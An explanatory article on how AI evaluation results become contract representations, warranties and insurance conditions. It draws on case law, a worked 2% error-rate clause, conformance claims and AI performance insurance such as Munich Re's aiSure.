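# What happens when AI evaluation results become binding contract terms

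## From test result to contractual promise

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Companies that build or sell AI publish the results as scores on standard sets of tasks, accounts of testers' attempts to make a system misbehave, and reports from auditors. Insurers, government buyers and companies that license AI models have begun to write these results into contracts, so a wrong or unrepeatable result can void an insurance policy, trigger a payment or end a deal. A *binding result* is an evaluation result that a contract uses as a representation, warranty, condition or payment trigger.

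A test designer wants to know which conclusions a score supports, while a contract lawyer wants to know who stated it, to whom, and whether the speaker accepted responsibility for it. A score can be a sound measurement without creating any obligation, and a supplier can bind itself to a score that measures very little of what the buyer needs.

### Benchmark scores, red-team findings and attestations

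A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A score records how one system did on those tasks under one procedure, and if the benchmark is well designed, the score also helps predict how the system will do on similar tasks. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a legal-reasoning test that provides the materials needed to answer each question. A high score is evidence of how the model will do on further questions written to the same rules, but not that it can find current law, because the test never requires a search.

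Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. In one dataset that Reynolds discusses, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of model and benchmark, the median change in the overall score was under one percentage point, while scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven points. A buyer who saw only the overall score would not know that scores had fallen on some questions and risen on others.

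In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A finding proves that a particular failure is possible in the system under test. It gives no rate for ordinary use, because the testers were trying to cause failures, and a report without findings may mean only that the testing was brief, not that the system is safe. Even a run of clean results on ordinary work does not settle the rate. Reynolds points out that 200 legal memos without an untraceable citation do not establish that the rate of such citations is zero. A supplier can therefore sensibly promise in a contract to have repaired the failures in a red-team report, but no red team can verify a promise that no others exist.

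An attestation is a signed statement by an auditor or company officer that stated facts or controls hold. It is valuable because an identifiable person vouches for those facts, but it covers only what that person checked. An auditor may truthfully attest that a company keeps complete incident logs even if the logs are useless for judging performance. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give the example of self-driving cars. California collected reports of "disengagements" during road tests, along with the miles each company drove. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so even accurate reports could not show whose cars were safer. Lin and colleagues also describe a tension in every audit of a running system, where the operator has the fullest records but also the strongest interest in the outcome, and an independent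 outsider has poorer access.

### Representations, warranties and sales talk

A *representation* is a statement of present or past fact that induces someone to enter a contract. A *warranty* is a contractual promise that something is or will be true. A *condition* is a term so important that the other party can end the contract if it is not met. *Puffery* is sales talk too vague for anyone to check, and a *disclaimer* is wording a party uses to try to avoid being bound.

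Lawyers use "warranty" in more than one sense. In the 1956 English case *Oscar Chess v Williams* (BAILII), Lord Justice Denning observed that the word had meant a binding promise for 300 years, but that some lawyers had recently begun using it for a minor term, as opposed to a vital "condition". English insurance law gives it a still stricter meaning. A drafter does better to state what happens if a system fails a test than to rely on the word "warranty".

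In the United States the starting point is the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that the states enact in their own versions. Under New York's section 2-313 (New York State Senate, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, 2014), a seller can create an express warranty by affirming a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing a sample or model (meaning a specimen). The statement or sample must become "part of the basis of the bargain", roughly, part of what the buyer agreed to buy. The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty, but mere opinion or praise does not create one.

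So a supplier who tells a buyer that an assistant "gets fewer than 2% of claims wrong" has affirmed a fact, while one who calls it "industry leading" has probably promised nothing. Shumaker's *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, a law firm's guide for buyers, warns that AI demonstrations usually run on narrow data and sometimes follow a script. Under the rule on samples, a buyer who relied on such a demonstration when signing could still argue that it was a sample to which the delivered system must conform. That argument is uncertain, partly because this part of the Code governs sales of goods. American courts have disagreed about how far it covers software, and its application to hosted services is even less certain. A buyer of a hosted assistant should therefore have the warranty written into the contract.

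Whether a statement counts as fact or puffery depends on whether anyone could verify it. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a securities case over the lending company Upstart, in which a federal court in Ohio treated "fairly magical thing" as harmless optimism about an AI model but allowed claims over a stated "significant advantage" compared with models based on traditional FICO credit scores. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Delaware's Chancery Court similarly refused to excuse false claims about AI as sales talk where a company had presented its AI as a working product to attract investment. Contract courts need not follow these investor cases, but a percentage on a named test is much easier to verify than an "advantage".

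Disclaimers give suppliers limited protection once an express warranty exists. Under New York's section 2-316 (New York State Senate, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, 2014), a court reads the warranty and the disclaimer together where it reasonably can, and otherwise the disclaimer fails. However, the parol evidence rule can keep earlier statements out of a dispute when the parties have signed a final written agreement. "As is" wording removes *implied* warranties, which the law adds by itself. A buyer who has examined the goods or a sample as fully as desired also gets no implied warranty against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. A buyer who runs a careful pilot and misses an obvious weakness may therefore be worse off on this point than one who had no chance to test.

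English courts decide whether a statement was also a promise by looking at the parties' words and conduct. In the Court of Appeal case *Dick Bentley Productions Ltd v Harold Smith (Motors) Ltd* (1965), a dealer sold a car after saying it had done only 20,000 miles since its engine and gearbox were replaced. The trial judge inferred that it had done nearly 100,000 miles in total, about half of them since the replacement. Lord Denning asked whether an intelligent bystander would infer a warranty. A statement made to induce a purchase is good initial ground for that inference if it succeeds, but the seller can rebut it by showing that he was free of fault and that it would be unreasonable to bind him. The dealer failed to do so because he could have obtained the car's history from its makers but didn't ask. The seller in *Oscar Chess* rebutted the inference because he had honestly repeated the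 year given in a second-hand car's log-book.

A supplier that quotes its own test score resembles the dealer. A reseller that passes on a score from the developer of the underlying model looks more like the seller with the log-book, though the resemblance is weaker if the reseller could have rerun the test at modest cost.

The label also affects what the disappointed party can claim. A false representation can lead to rescission, which cancels the contract from its start, or to damages for misrepresentation, whereas breach of an ordinary warranty leads to contract damages. English judges long assumed that a warranty that a fact is true is also a representation of that fact, so the buyer could choose between the two kinds of claim. Since *Sycamore Bidco v Breslin* (2012) they have mostly rejected that view. In that case the buyer paid about £16 million for a company, and factual warranties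 in the contract proved untrue. The contract capped warranty claims at roughly £6 million, and the judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim the buyer had brought in the hope of recovering more.

Tettenborn calls the newer position incoherent in *Stating Facts and Promising Their Truth* (*Law Quarterly Review*). In ordinary language, a seller who promises that a painting is a Picasso has also stated that it is one. That seems right linguistically, but nearly all the decisions go the other way, and a drafter has to plan for them. The article also discusses *The C Challenger* (2022), a shipping case in which the courts treated a fuel-consumption warranty as a promise about future performance, not a statement of present fact. An error-rate promise is much the same. "The assistant scored 1.4% in January" can be a representation, but "The assistant will score at most 2%" is only a promise. An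 English buyer who wants both kinds of protection should obtain both statements, with the January figure in a separate document before signature.

### How a published score enters a contract

Test results probably most often enter contract negotiations through a supplier's bid. The law firm Reed Smith advises organisations to request relevant benchmark information from AI suppliers when they invite proposals. A score in the supplier's proposal is a representation, since the supplier includes it to win the contract. Whether it is also a warranty depends on what the parties sign. Some contracts make the bid part of the agreement. Others contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which only the signed text counts, so the score may not be part of the contract even though the buyer remembers it as the reason for the purchase.

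Parties can instead attach the test report as a schedule. This settles which document they mean but leaves open what the supplier has promised about it. The supplier might be warranting that the report is genuine, that the system achieved the score on the date of the test, or that the delivered system will achieve it again. These are very different risks, and a bare reference to "the attached results" doesn't cover any of them well.

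In insurance, the statement usually comes from the buyer rather than the seller. A company that uses an AI system states the system's error rate on its application for cover, and the insurer relies on that figure when deciding whether to offer a policy and at what price. The applicant is often repeating the supplier's figure and may have had no way to check it, but it could lose its own policy if the figure is wrong.

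A contract can also incorporate a score by reference, for example by requiring that the system "perform in accordance with the supplier's published documentation". Such wording is easy to overlook. If the documentation is a web page that the supplier can edit, the supplier can lower its promise after signing, so the contract should identify a dated version and both sides should keep a copy.

### The 2% clause

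A simple invented example shows how much a clause of this kind has to settle. A supplier sells an assistant that reads insurance claim files and tells the buyer's claims handlers whether the policy covers the loss and how much is payable. In the sales talks the supplier offers the following promise: at most 2% wrong answers on a test of 500 cases. It looks precise, and almost every word of it is open to dispute. A workable version might read:

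> On 1 March a tester chosen by both parties will run version 4.1 of the assistant, with the prompts, policy database and settings in Schedule A, on 500 claim files. The tester will draw the files at random from those the buyer closed in the previous twelve months. An answer is wrong if it misstates whether the policy covers the loss, misstates the amount payable, or omits an exclusion that applies. The supplier promises that no more than ten of the 500 answers will be wrong. The promise lasts twelve months. If the supplier changes anything in Schedule A in that time, the tester will repeat the test on fresh files. If the assistant fails a test, the supplier has thirty days to repair it and pass another. If the supplier does not do so, the buyer may then end the contract and recover the year's fees.

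**Configuration** comes first in the clause because everything else depends on it. It is the exact system under test: model version, prompts, tools, settings and safeguards. Without it, the supplier could pass with an expensive model and deliver a cheaper one under the same product name. This can happen without bad faith because, as Shumaker notes, suppliers regularly update models, swap one underlying model for another, and change prompts and how a system retrieves documents. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes identifying the configuration by a digest, a short code computed from the system's components that changes whenever any of them does.

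The contract needs to specify how the **tasks** are chosen as well as how many there are. Five hundred broken-windscreen claims and five hundred disputed-liability claims are both "500 cases", and if the clause leaves the choice open, the supplier will want the windscreen claims because they are easier. Drawing cases at random from the buyer's own closed files prevents this, but it gives the tester access to sensitive records.

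The **metric** defines what counts as a wrong answer. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, whose website had claimed that its product's rate of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations was below 0.001%, also stated as one in 100,000. According to the law firm Troutman (2024), the company denied any violation but must disclose the meaning of any such metric in future advertising. In the claims example, a handler might count an answer as wrong because it omits an exclusion, while the supplier counts only false sentences. Even the fuller clause above does not cover refusals to answer, so an assistant that declined the hardest fifty files could pass easily.

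The **threshold** has to be either a count in the test or a rate in the wider world. In an invented study by Reynolds, 2 of 200 memos were defective. That observed rate of 1% is too high to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%, because the upper bound is 3.11%. The 2% clause uses a count instead. Ten wrong answers pass and eleven fail, so luck in the draw of files can decide a close case.

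If the contract names no **tester**, each side can commission its own test and produce its own number. Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark*, the second part of the firm's guide, recommends running tests on the equipment that the buyer will use after launch, and suggests an independent expert where stakes or distrust are high. If the contract gives no **date** for a claim such as "scores 1.4%", nobody can test the claim against a particular version of the product, because a representation is true or false as of the moment someone makes it.

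**Expiry** protects both sides. A supplier that makes an open-ended promise is answering for a business it does not control, since the buyer may introduce policies the assistant was not tested on. deVadoss compares a test result to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which stays effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules. The clause requires a new test when the system changes, because if a change ended the promise, the supplier could escape it by changing a setting. Without a stated **remedy**, the buyer must rely on the general law and prove what the wrong answers cost.

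### A score for a model and a promise about a deployment

A supplier might cite the underlying model's existing good score instead of testing on the buyer's files. The Workado case shows why this is risky. The company advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and the company had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order of 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The order concerns consumer protection law, but a buyer who had made the 98% figure a warranty without specifying the type of text would have faced a serious dispute over what the figure covered.

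Reynolds uses the term *projectibility* for the underlying question of whether evidence from observed cases justifies conclusions about specified cases that nobody has observed yet. Projectibility belongs to a particular inference, so a benchmark can be projectible to more questions of its own kind but not to professional work. To check an inference, Reynolds compares the test with the intended use on five points: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the recorded outcome, and the period. A public insurance quiz and the claims assistant differ on all five. The quiz tests a bare model on short questions with the relevant text supplied, counts correct answers, and dates from last year. The buyer uses a model with a policy database and a set of prompts, on long and untidy files, under review by handlers, and cares about wrong payments next year.

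Suppliers often try to bridge such gaps by combining studies. Reynolds's central claim is that good evidence for each step does not add up to good evidence for the whole:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Evidence can be sufficient for each of two inferences but not for a conclusion that depends on both. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions about text it is given, and reviewing lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a product's drafts. A fifth of the final memos could still omit a decisive case, because the benchmark never tested searching and the lawyers checked only the citations already in the drafts. Something similar has happened with real products. Legal-research vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations on the grounds that the tools drew on trusted databases. In a 2025 evaluation cited by Reynolds, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations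 on more than 17% of queries for the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products.

Human review causes a subtler problem, and it bears directly on the claims assistant. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the defects in its drafts, and Z the defects that remain after review. For a given population of work,

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

The chance of a final outcome at a given benchmark score is found by multiplying the chance of each possible state of the draft at that score by the chance of the outcome given both the draft and the score, then adding the products. A typical study of reviewers measures only P(Z | D), the chance of the final outcome given the draft. Using that as the second factor is safe if the score gives no further information about how well review works, but it may well give some. Stronger systems may make more fluent mistakes, which handlers are more inclined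 to trust. An average catch rate would then overstate how well review works for the systems with the best scores.

As a remedy, Reynolds proposes testing the whole workflow directly on the user's own cases. In an invented study, a law firm tries one frozen system on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, and lawyers review every memo. One defective memo gets through review in the termination group and 18 in the notice group, though both tasks are employment law and the software and review procedure are the same. The numbers are illustrative and aren't evidence of how often such differences occur, but the example shows why a promise for "legal research" or "claims" is too broad. Such a test also replaces the benchmark rather than confirming it, because the firm learns whether the system works on these requests but not whether the public score predicted that.

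deVadoss arrives at a similar place from the side of regulation. On this account a benchmark score is a property of a model under one protocol, while an obligation attaches to a deployment, which includes the prompts, tools, fallback and rules for when the system acts. What one can promise about a deployment is a failure rate under a declared mix of cases. If a share q_c of cases is of type c, and the system fails on that type with probability p_c, the overall failure rate is p̄(q) = Σ_c q_c p_c. A *conformance claim* is then a list of eight items:

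κ = (a, q̂, τ, α, β, H, π_f, Π)

The claim is that p̄(q̂) < τ for configuration a. A fresh audit certifies it at level α, and monitoring continues at level β for H cases. The operator replaces the system with the fallback π_f if the monitor raises an alarm, the configuration no longer matches, or the claim expires.

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in the 2% clause |
|---|---|---|
| a | Digest of the exact configuration | Version 4.1 and Schedule A |
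| q̂ | Declared mix of cases | Random draw from a year of closed files |
| τ | Failure threshold | 2% |
| α | Permitted chance of certifying a system that fails at τ or worse | None: the clause counts errors and sets no confidence level |
| β | Error level of the monitoring after launch | None |
| H | Horizon, as a number of cases | Twelve months |
| π_f | Fallback if the claim lapses | None: handlers would presumably work unaided |
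| Π | Range of decision rules that the system may follow | None, unless Schedule A limits the assistant to advice |

The 2% clause doesn't provide for monitoring between tests, so if the assistant deteriorates in April without a change by the supplier, nobody may notice until someone complains. The conformance claim, in turn, includes no price, payment or right to end a contract.

An inaccurate declared mix q̂ can cause the largest financial losses. Suppose the assistant errs on 1% of routine claims and 6% of disputed ones. If the test contains 90% routine claims, the expected error rate is 1.5%, well within the promised rate. If the buyer's real work is 60% routine, the rate is 3%, even though the software is the same. deVadoss proves that the gap between two such rates cannot exceed the share of cases one would have to move to turn one mix into the other, times the difference between the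 highest and lowest error rates. In the example, this limit is 0.3 × 5 percentage points, or 1.5 points, which equals the actual gap.

A supplier that chooses the mix of cases has an incentive to favour easy ones. deVadoss simulated 500 artificial settings with a 5% failure threshold and let the deployer tilt the declared mix towards easy cases. In the 421 settings where the true failure rate exceeded that threshold, the chance of a wrongful pass rose from 0.2% to about 46%. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but its size in practice is unknown because the simulation involved no real AI system and assumed that the deployer would tilt the mix as far as it benefited from doing so.

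Even a representative mix of test cases can hide a small group for which the system works badly. In another of deVadoss's calculations, 1% of cases fail at a rate of 15% and the rest at 2%. An audit of 400 cases passes this system against the 5% threshold about 85% of the time. The auditor would need to draw 31,200 cases in their natural proportions to give a separate guarantee for the small group. A buyer worried about flood claims from a single region, for example, should ask for a separate sample of those claims, because no realistic overall test will give enough protection.

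Neither party can write a good deployment promise alone. Reynolds notes that a developer knows the model build, the test conditions and the changes that would make a result obsolete, while only the user can observe its own cases, its reviewers and the errors that reach a customer. In the claims example, the supplier can fill in Schedule A, but the buyer holds the files. If the buyer will not let a tester sample those files, the supplier has good reason to promise only the score its system achieved on someone else's cases.

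## Insurance: test results in applications, prices and payouts

Suppose the buyer of the claims assistant is an insurance company that wants liability cover from another insurer against lawsuits over the assistant's mistakes. If the buyer's application misstates the assistant's error rate, the buyer could lose its policy. The liability insurer can also require the assistant to keep passing tests while the policy runs, use the test score to set the premium, or promise to pay if the score drops.

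### False statements on an application

The most useful precedent comes from cyber insurance. In March 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. Hackers had attacked ICS with ransomware in December 2020, using an administrator's username and password. ICS told Travelers about the attack and said it had since improved its security. Its president signed an attestation that the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, for administrative or privileged access.

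The policy took effect on 4 April, and ICS suffered another ransomware attack in May. *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (Insurance Journal, 2022) reports that Travelers alleged ICS had multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, and not on the server or any other digital asset. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, arguing that it would never have issued the policy had it known this. About seven weeks later the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start. Insurance Journal reported that they agreed nobody would be covered for past, present or future claims, and that each side would pay its own costs. The court made the order on 30 August, according to *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, a law firm's account of the case by Bortnick and Meer.

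Because ICS agreed to the rescission, no judge ruled on whether the attestation was false or how much it had mattered to Travelers. The case is therefore weak as legal authority but better as evidence of how insurers behave. Travelers accepted the signed statement when it sold the policy and discovered the problem only after a loss.

ICS did use multi-factor authentication, but allegedly in fewer places than it had attested. A company can easily make the same mistake with an AI test report. If it has tested only one of its five AI systems and answers "yes" to the question "Do you test your AI systems for accuracy?", it has arguably misled the insurer about the other four.

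A statement about an error rate is harder to disprove than one about a security control. An investigator can inspect a server to see whether multi-factor authentication is on. But if the buyer wrote that the assistant had a 1.4% error rate in a January test, a bad month in June does not make that false. The insurer would have to show that the testers used a different version, left out difficult files or reported the best of several attempts. A buyer who writes that the assistant "gets fewer than 2% of claims wrong" takes a much larger risk, because the insurer has a reason to recount the errors after any big loss.

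Bortnick and Meer point out that the average chief executive may not fully understand the technical questions on a cyber insurance application, and they advise applicants to have evidence ready for every answer. An officer who signs an application that includes a supplier's error rate would be safer naming the test, its date and the version tested than stating the number as the company's own. The company should also obtain a matching warranty from the supplier, so that it can sue the supplier if it loses the policy because of that figure.

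Whether an applicant can lose its cover over an honest mistake depends on the governing law, which in the United States varies by state. Under the Illinois Insurance Code, a false statement in a written application can defeat a policy if the applicant meant to deceive, or if the statement materially affected the insurer's acceptance of the risk or the hazard it assumed. Travelers used nearly the same words in its filing. The Illinois rule does not require intent, so an applicant that innocently repeats a supplier's false score can lose its cover. Under New York's statute, the test is whether the insurer would have refused to make the contract if it had known the facts. Texas courts have generally also required the insurer to prove intent to deceive.

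The United Kingdom's Insurance Act 2015 gives business customers more protection. A business must make a "fair presentation" of the risk, in which material statements of fact are substantially correct and statements of expectation or belief are made in good faith. An applicant that reported 1.4% when the test showed 1.5% would probably have satisfied this duty. If the applicant broke the duty deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can avoid the policy and keep the premium. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done after a fair presentation. If it would have refused to insure the applicant, it can avoid the policy but must return the premium. If it would have charged £100,000 instead of £60,000, it can reduce the payout to 60% of the claim.

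ICS might not have fared much better under these rules, since Travelers said it would not have issued the policy. The rules matter more for AI scores, because an insurer that knew the true score would often have raised the price instead of refusing coverage.

Section 9 of the Act also stops insurers from using a declaration on the application form to turn a business applicant's answers into warranties. Insurers used to do this by declaring that the answers were the "basis of the contract". In *Dawsons v Bonnin* (1922), a firm gave the wrong address for where it kept a lorry. The House of Lords held that the insurer did not have to pay when the lorry burned, although the mistake was immaterial to the risk. The parties cannot contract out of section 9 to the applicant's disadvantage. An error rate on an application therefore remains a representation, but the insurer can still write a specific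 warranty about testing into the policy itself.

### Tests as a continuing condition

An application describes a system at one moment, and the system may change the following week, so an insurer has good reason to want regular tests for as long as the policy lasts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes such tests in a blueprint for insuring AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which combines AI standards, audits and insurance, and two of AIUC's founders are among the co-authors. The co-authors also include employees of large insurers, brokers and AI companies, though according to the report, authors do not necessarily endorse all its claims.

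In this scheme, an insurer has contractual grounds to refuse a claim if the company falls out of compliance with a standard. Trout and colleagues compare this to cyber policies, where a lapsed or misrepresented certificate under the security standard ISO 27001 can lead to a coverage dispute. They suggest technical tests as often as every quarter and a full audit each year. Audits could have two rounds, with time in between for the company to fix problems. A company that didn't fix them would face a higher premium or non-renewal, both much milder than an unpaid claim.

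They also want standards to change quickly, because attack methods do. A company that promises to stay certified for a year may therefore be promising to meet requirements that nobody has written yet. A drafter could deal with this by naming one version of the standard for the policy year, or by giving the company a fixed period to adapt to each revision.

It also matters whether the company promises to *take* a test or to *pass* it, because the company can control whether a test happens but passing depends partly on luck. An assistant with a true error rate of 1.5% has about a 14% chance of making more than ten errors on 500 randomly drawn files. If it takes a fresh test every quarter, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 44%. An insurer that treated each failure as a breach would quite often suspend cover for a system that was better than promised.

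Under English law, any breach of an insurance warranty used to end the insurer's liability automatically from the date of the breach, even if the customer corrected it before a loss and even if it had nothing to do with the loss. Section 10 of the 2015 Act replaced this rule with a suspension of cover. Suppose the buyer warrants that its assistant will stay certified, the certificate lapses on 1 April, and the buyer renews it on 20 May. The insurer is not liable for a loss on 10 April, but it is liable for one on 1 June, unless that loss is attributable to something that happened during the lapse. A loss that only appears in September could therefore be uninsured if it results from a wrong decision the assistant made in April.

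A buyer can't undo a missed deadline, but under section 10 the breach counts as remedied once the risk is again essentially what the parties originally contemplated. If the assistant passes the test late, that would usually be good evidence of this.

Section 11 applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the customer shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. If a handler decided a file without using the assistant, a lapsed certificate for the assistant should not defeat a claim over that file. If the assistant misread the file, the customer has a much harder case, because a test might have exposed the fault.

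The section does not cover terms that define the risk as a whole, so an insurer might write a policy for "liability arising from certified AI systems" and argue that an uncertified system was never insured. Insurers of businesses can also contract out of sections 10 and 11 if the wording is clear and they draw it to the customer's attention in time.

Under a related rule in New York insurance law, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increases the risk of loss within the cover. This rule concerns the risk under the policy, whereas section 11 concerns the loss that occurred. A skipped test could therefore defeat a claim in New York even if the customer can show that skipping it made no difference to the accident.

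### Scores in place of loss data

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few claims from businesses that use AI. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI barely appear. Trout and colleagues say that public databases also rarely record what an incident cost, and that the existing data will quickly become outdated. They cite estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months.

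Insurers have priced a new technology without much history before. Early insurers of nuclear power put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Nuclear insurers employed engineers and inspected plants, and Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to use test results in a similar way. Their schematic price formula is, in shorter notation:

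Premium = (S × P × E × F × K × A) / (1 − m)

Here S is the average cost of an incident, P is its probability per unit of use, and E is the amount of use. F adjusts for the system's design, K for the industry, and A for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. The insurer's profit margin is m. Red-teaming finds the worst things a system can be made to do, which helps estimate how large S could become. Tests under ordinary working conditions help estimate P.

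Suppose the claims assistant handles 100,000 files a year and gives a wrong answer on 2% of them, the handlers miss one wrong answer in fifty, and each missed error costs $5,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If the insurer sets a margin of 20% of the premium and makes no other adjustments, the premium is $250,000. But if the 2% comes from ten errors in a test of 500 files, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%, which gives premiums from about $125,000 to $450,000. The test also doesn't measure how many errors the handlers miss or what each one costs, so the insurer has to get two of the most important numbers from other sources.

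Even an exact error rate would leave out correlated losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices, causing thousands of identical claims. The problem is worse across an insurer's customers. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models. If one provider releases a faulty update, many separately tested systems could deteriorate on the same day. An insurer that priced each system correctly from that system's score could still fall far short of the money needed to pay the claims.

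Trout and colleagues regard public benchmarks as useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular deployment. For pricing, they prefer tests built around the customer's own tasks, as Reynolds does.

Better test results could also reduce *adverse selection*, in which an insurer attracts the worst risks because customers know more about themselves than it does. Suppose half of all applicants have expected AI losses of $100,000 a year and half have expected losses of $500,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each at least $300,000. The lower-risk firms find this too expensive and leave, so the price has to rise to $500,000 for the rest. If a test separates the two groups, the insurer can offer the lower-risk firms a price they will accept.

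Trout and colleagues consider this risk high for AI agents because two products that look alike can have very different safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models were similar in capability and age, but the results varied widely, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. They recommend lower premiums for customers that share test scores and give testers deeper access. But customers who can choose which scores to share will tend to share the good ones. An insurer would need to see every test from a given period, or commission its own, to tell whether a customer's good scores reflect careful work or selective sharing.

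Cyber insurance offers some evidence that choosing customers carefully reduces insurers' losses. Between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware surged, the gap in loss ratio (the share of premiums spent on claims) between the best and worst quarters of large American cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues attribute part of this to better selection and loss control. However, they grouped the insurers by loss ratio, so a gap would have appeared even if the results were pure luck. The widening is more informative, but a year of unusually large claims would also produce it.

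AIUC is already trying to sell this model. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company offers a standard called AIUC-1, audits in which testers try to make an agent fail, and liability policies priced according to how safe the system is. The policies cover harm such as an agent exposing personal data or misquoting tax information. AIUC's chief executive predicted a $500 billion market by 2030. That looks very optimistic, given that Trout and colleagues put worldwide cyber premiums at about $16 billion after several decades of growth.

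### Payment for a measured shortfall

In the arrangements above, a test result affects how much an insurer charges or whether it pays for a later accident. Under a performance guarantee, the insurer pays because the result itself is poor. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold this kind of insurance since 2018 under the name aiSure. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that few customers bought it at first, but that business grew enough for Munich Re to create a dedicated team in 2021.

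The arrangement usually starts with a guarantee from an AI supplier to its customer. Slides from a Munich Re presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) show the supplier taking out insurance against the penalties it would owe under that guarantee. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a version that Munich Re offers with Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer. From these and Munich Re's own accounts, the steps are roughly as follows:

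1. The supplier proposes a guarantee, such as that a fraud detector will identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.
2. The insurer compares the model's past predictions with what actually happened, to see whether the promised level is realistic. For the fraud-prevention company Fraugster, according to Munich Re's *Case Study* of that firm, Munich Re's data scientists examined the software before the guarantee was offered.
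3. The parties write the threshold into the policy. Mosaic sets it separately for each customer. Its other examples are a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price and a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects.
4. During the policy, the parties compare new predictions with real outcomes.
5. If the model misses the threshold, the supplier owes its customer the agreed compensation, and the insurer reimburses the supplier.

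Mosaic and Munich Re's AI-specific insurance for developers has an initial limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Mixides (2026).

One number is rarely enough for a guarantee. A fraud detector can identify 100% of fraud by flagging every transaction, so a sensible guarantee would also limit false alarms. In all three examples, someone can later observe the outcome, whether it is a sale price, a defect or a fraud. A claims assistant's accuracy is harder to check, because the right answer to a coverage question may be in dispute. To insure the 2% clause, the parties would have to agree on who marks the answers. They could then insure the supplier's obligation to refund the year's fees, which is a known sum.

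Insurance also lets a supplier promise more than it safely could alone. The presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society distinguishes *covariate shift*, where the inputs change, from *concept drift*, where the right answer for a given input changes. For the claims assistant, a sudden increase in flood claims could cause the first, and a court ruling on what an exclusion means could cause the second. Without insurance, a supplier would want to exclude both from its warranty. On its *aiSure* page, Munich Re advertises that its cover for MKIII, a company that sells AI software to lenders, includes data drift and shifts in borrower behaviour.

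MKIII's loan model is the best-documented example of two insurance sellers backing the same product, although important details are missing. The model predicts loan defaults for credit unions from over 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on data from more than five million loans. In August 2025 Munich Re announced in its *Case Study* of MKIII that aiSure covers the company's losses from inaccurate predictions. In November Armilla AI (2025) announced its own warranty for the model. Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that assesses and sells insurance on behalf of the insurers that carry the risk. It designed an AI product warranty and an AI liability policy during a Lloyd's start-up programme, according to the Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*.

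Armilla evaluated the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness across different kinds of borrower and, after the model passed, issued a warranty backed by insurers. If accuracy falls below the level Armilla verified, the warranty pays compensation for verified losses. Neither company's announcement gives the accuracy threshold, the payment limit or the measurement period. The announcements also don't explain whether the two covers share the same losses, apply in sequence or protect different parties, so a credit union would need the contracts to learn these terms.

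Measuring a loan model also takes longer than measuring most software, because some borrowers default only after years. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Armilla advertises the warranty as a way to avoid lengthy pilot phases. The warranty may compensate a credit union for some bad loans after they are made, but a credit union whose members differ from the borrowers in the evaluation would still learn a lot from a pilot.

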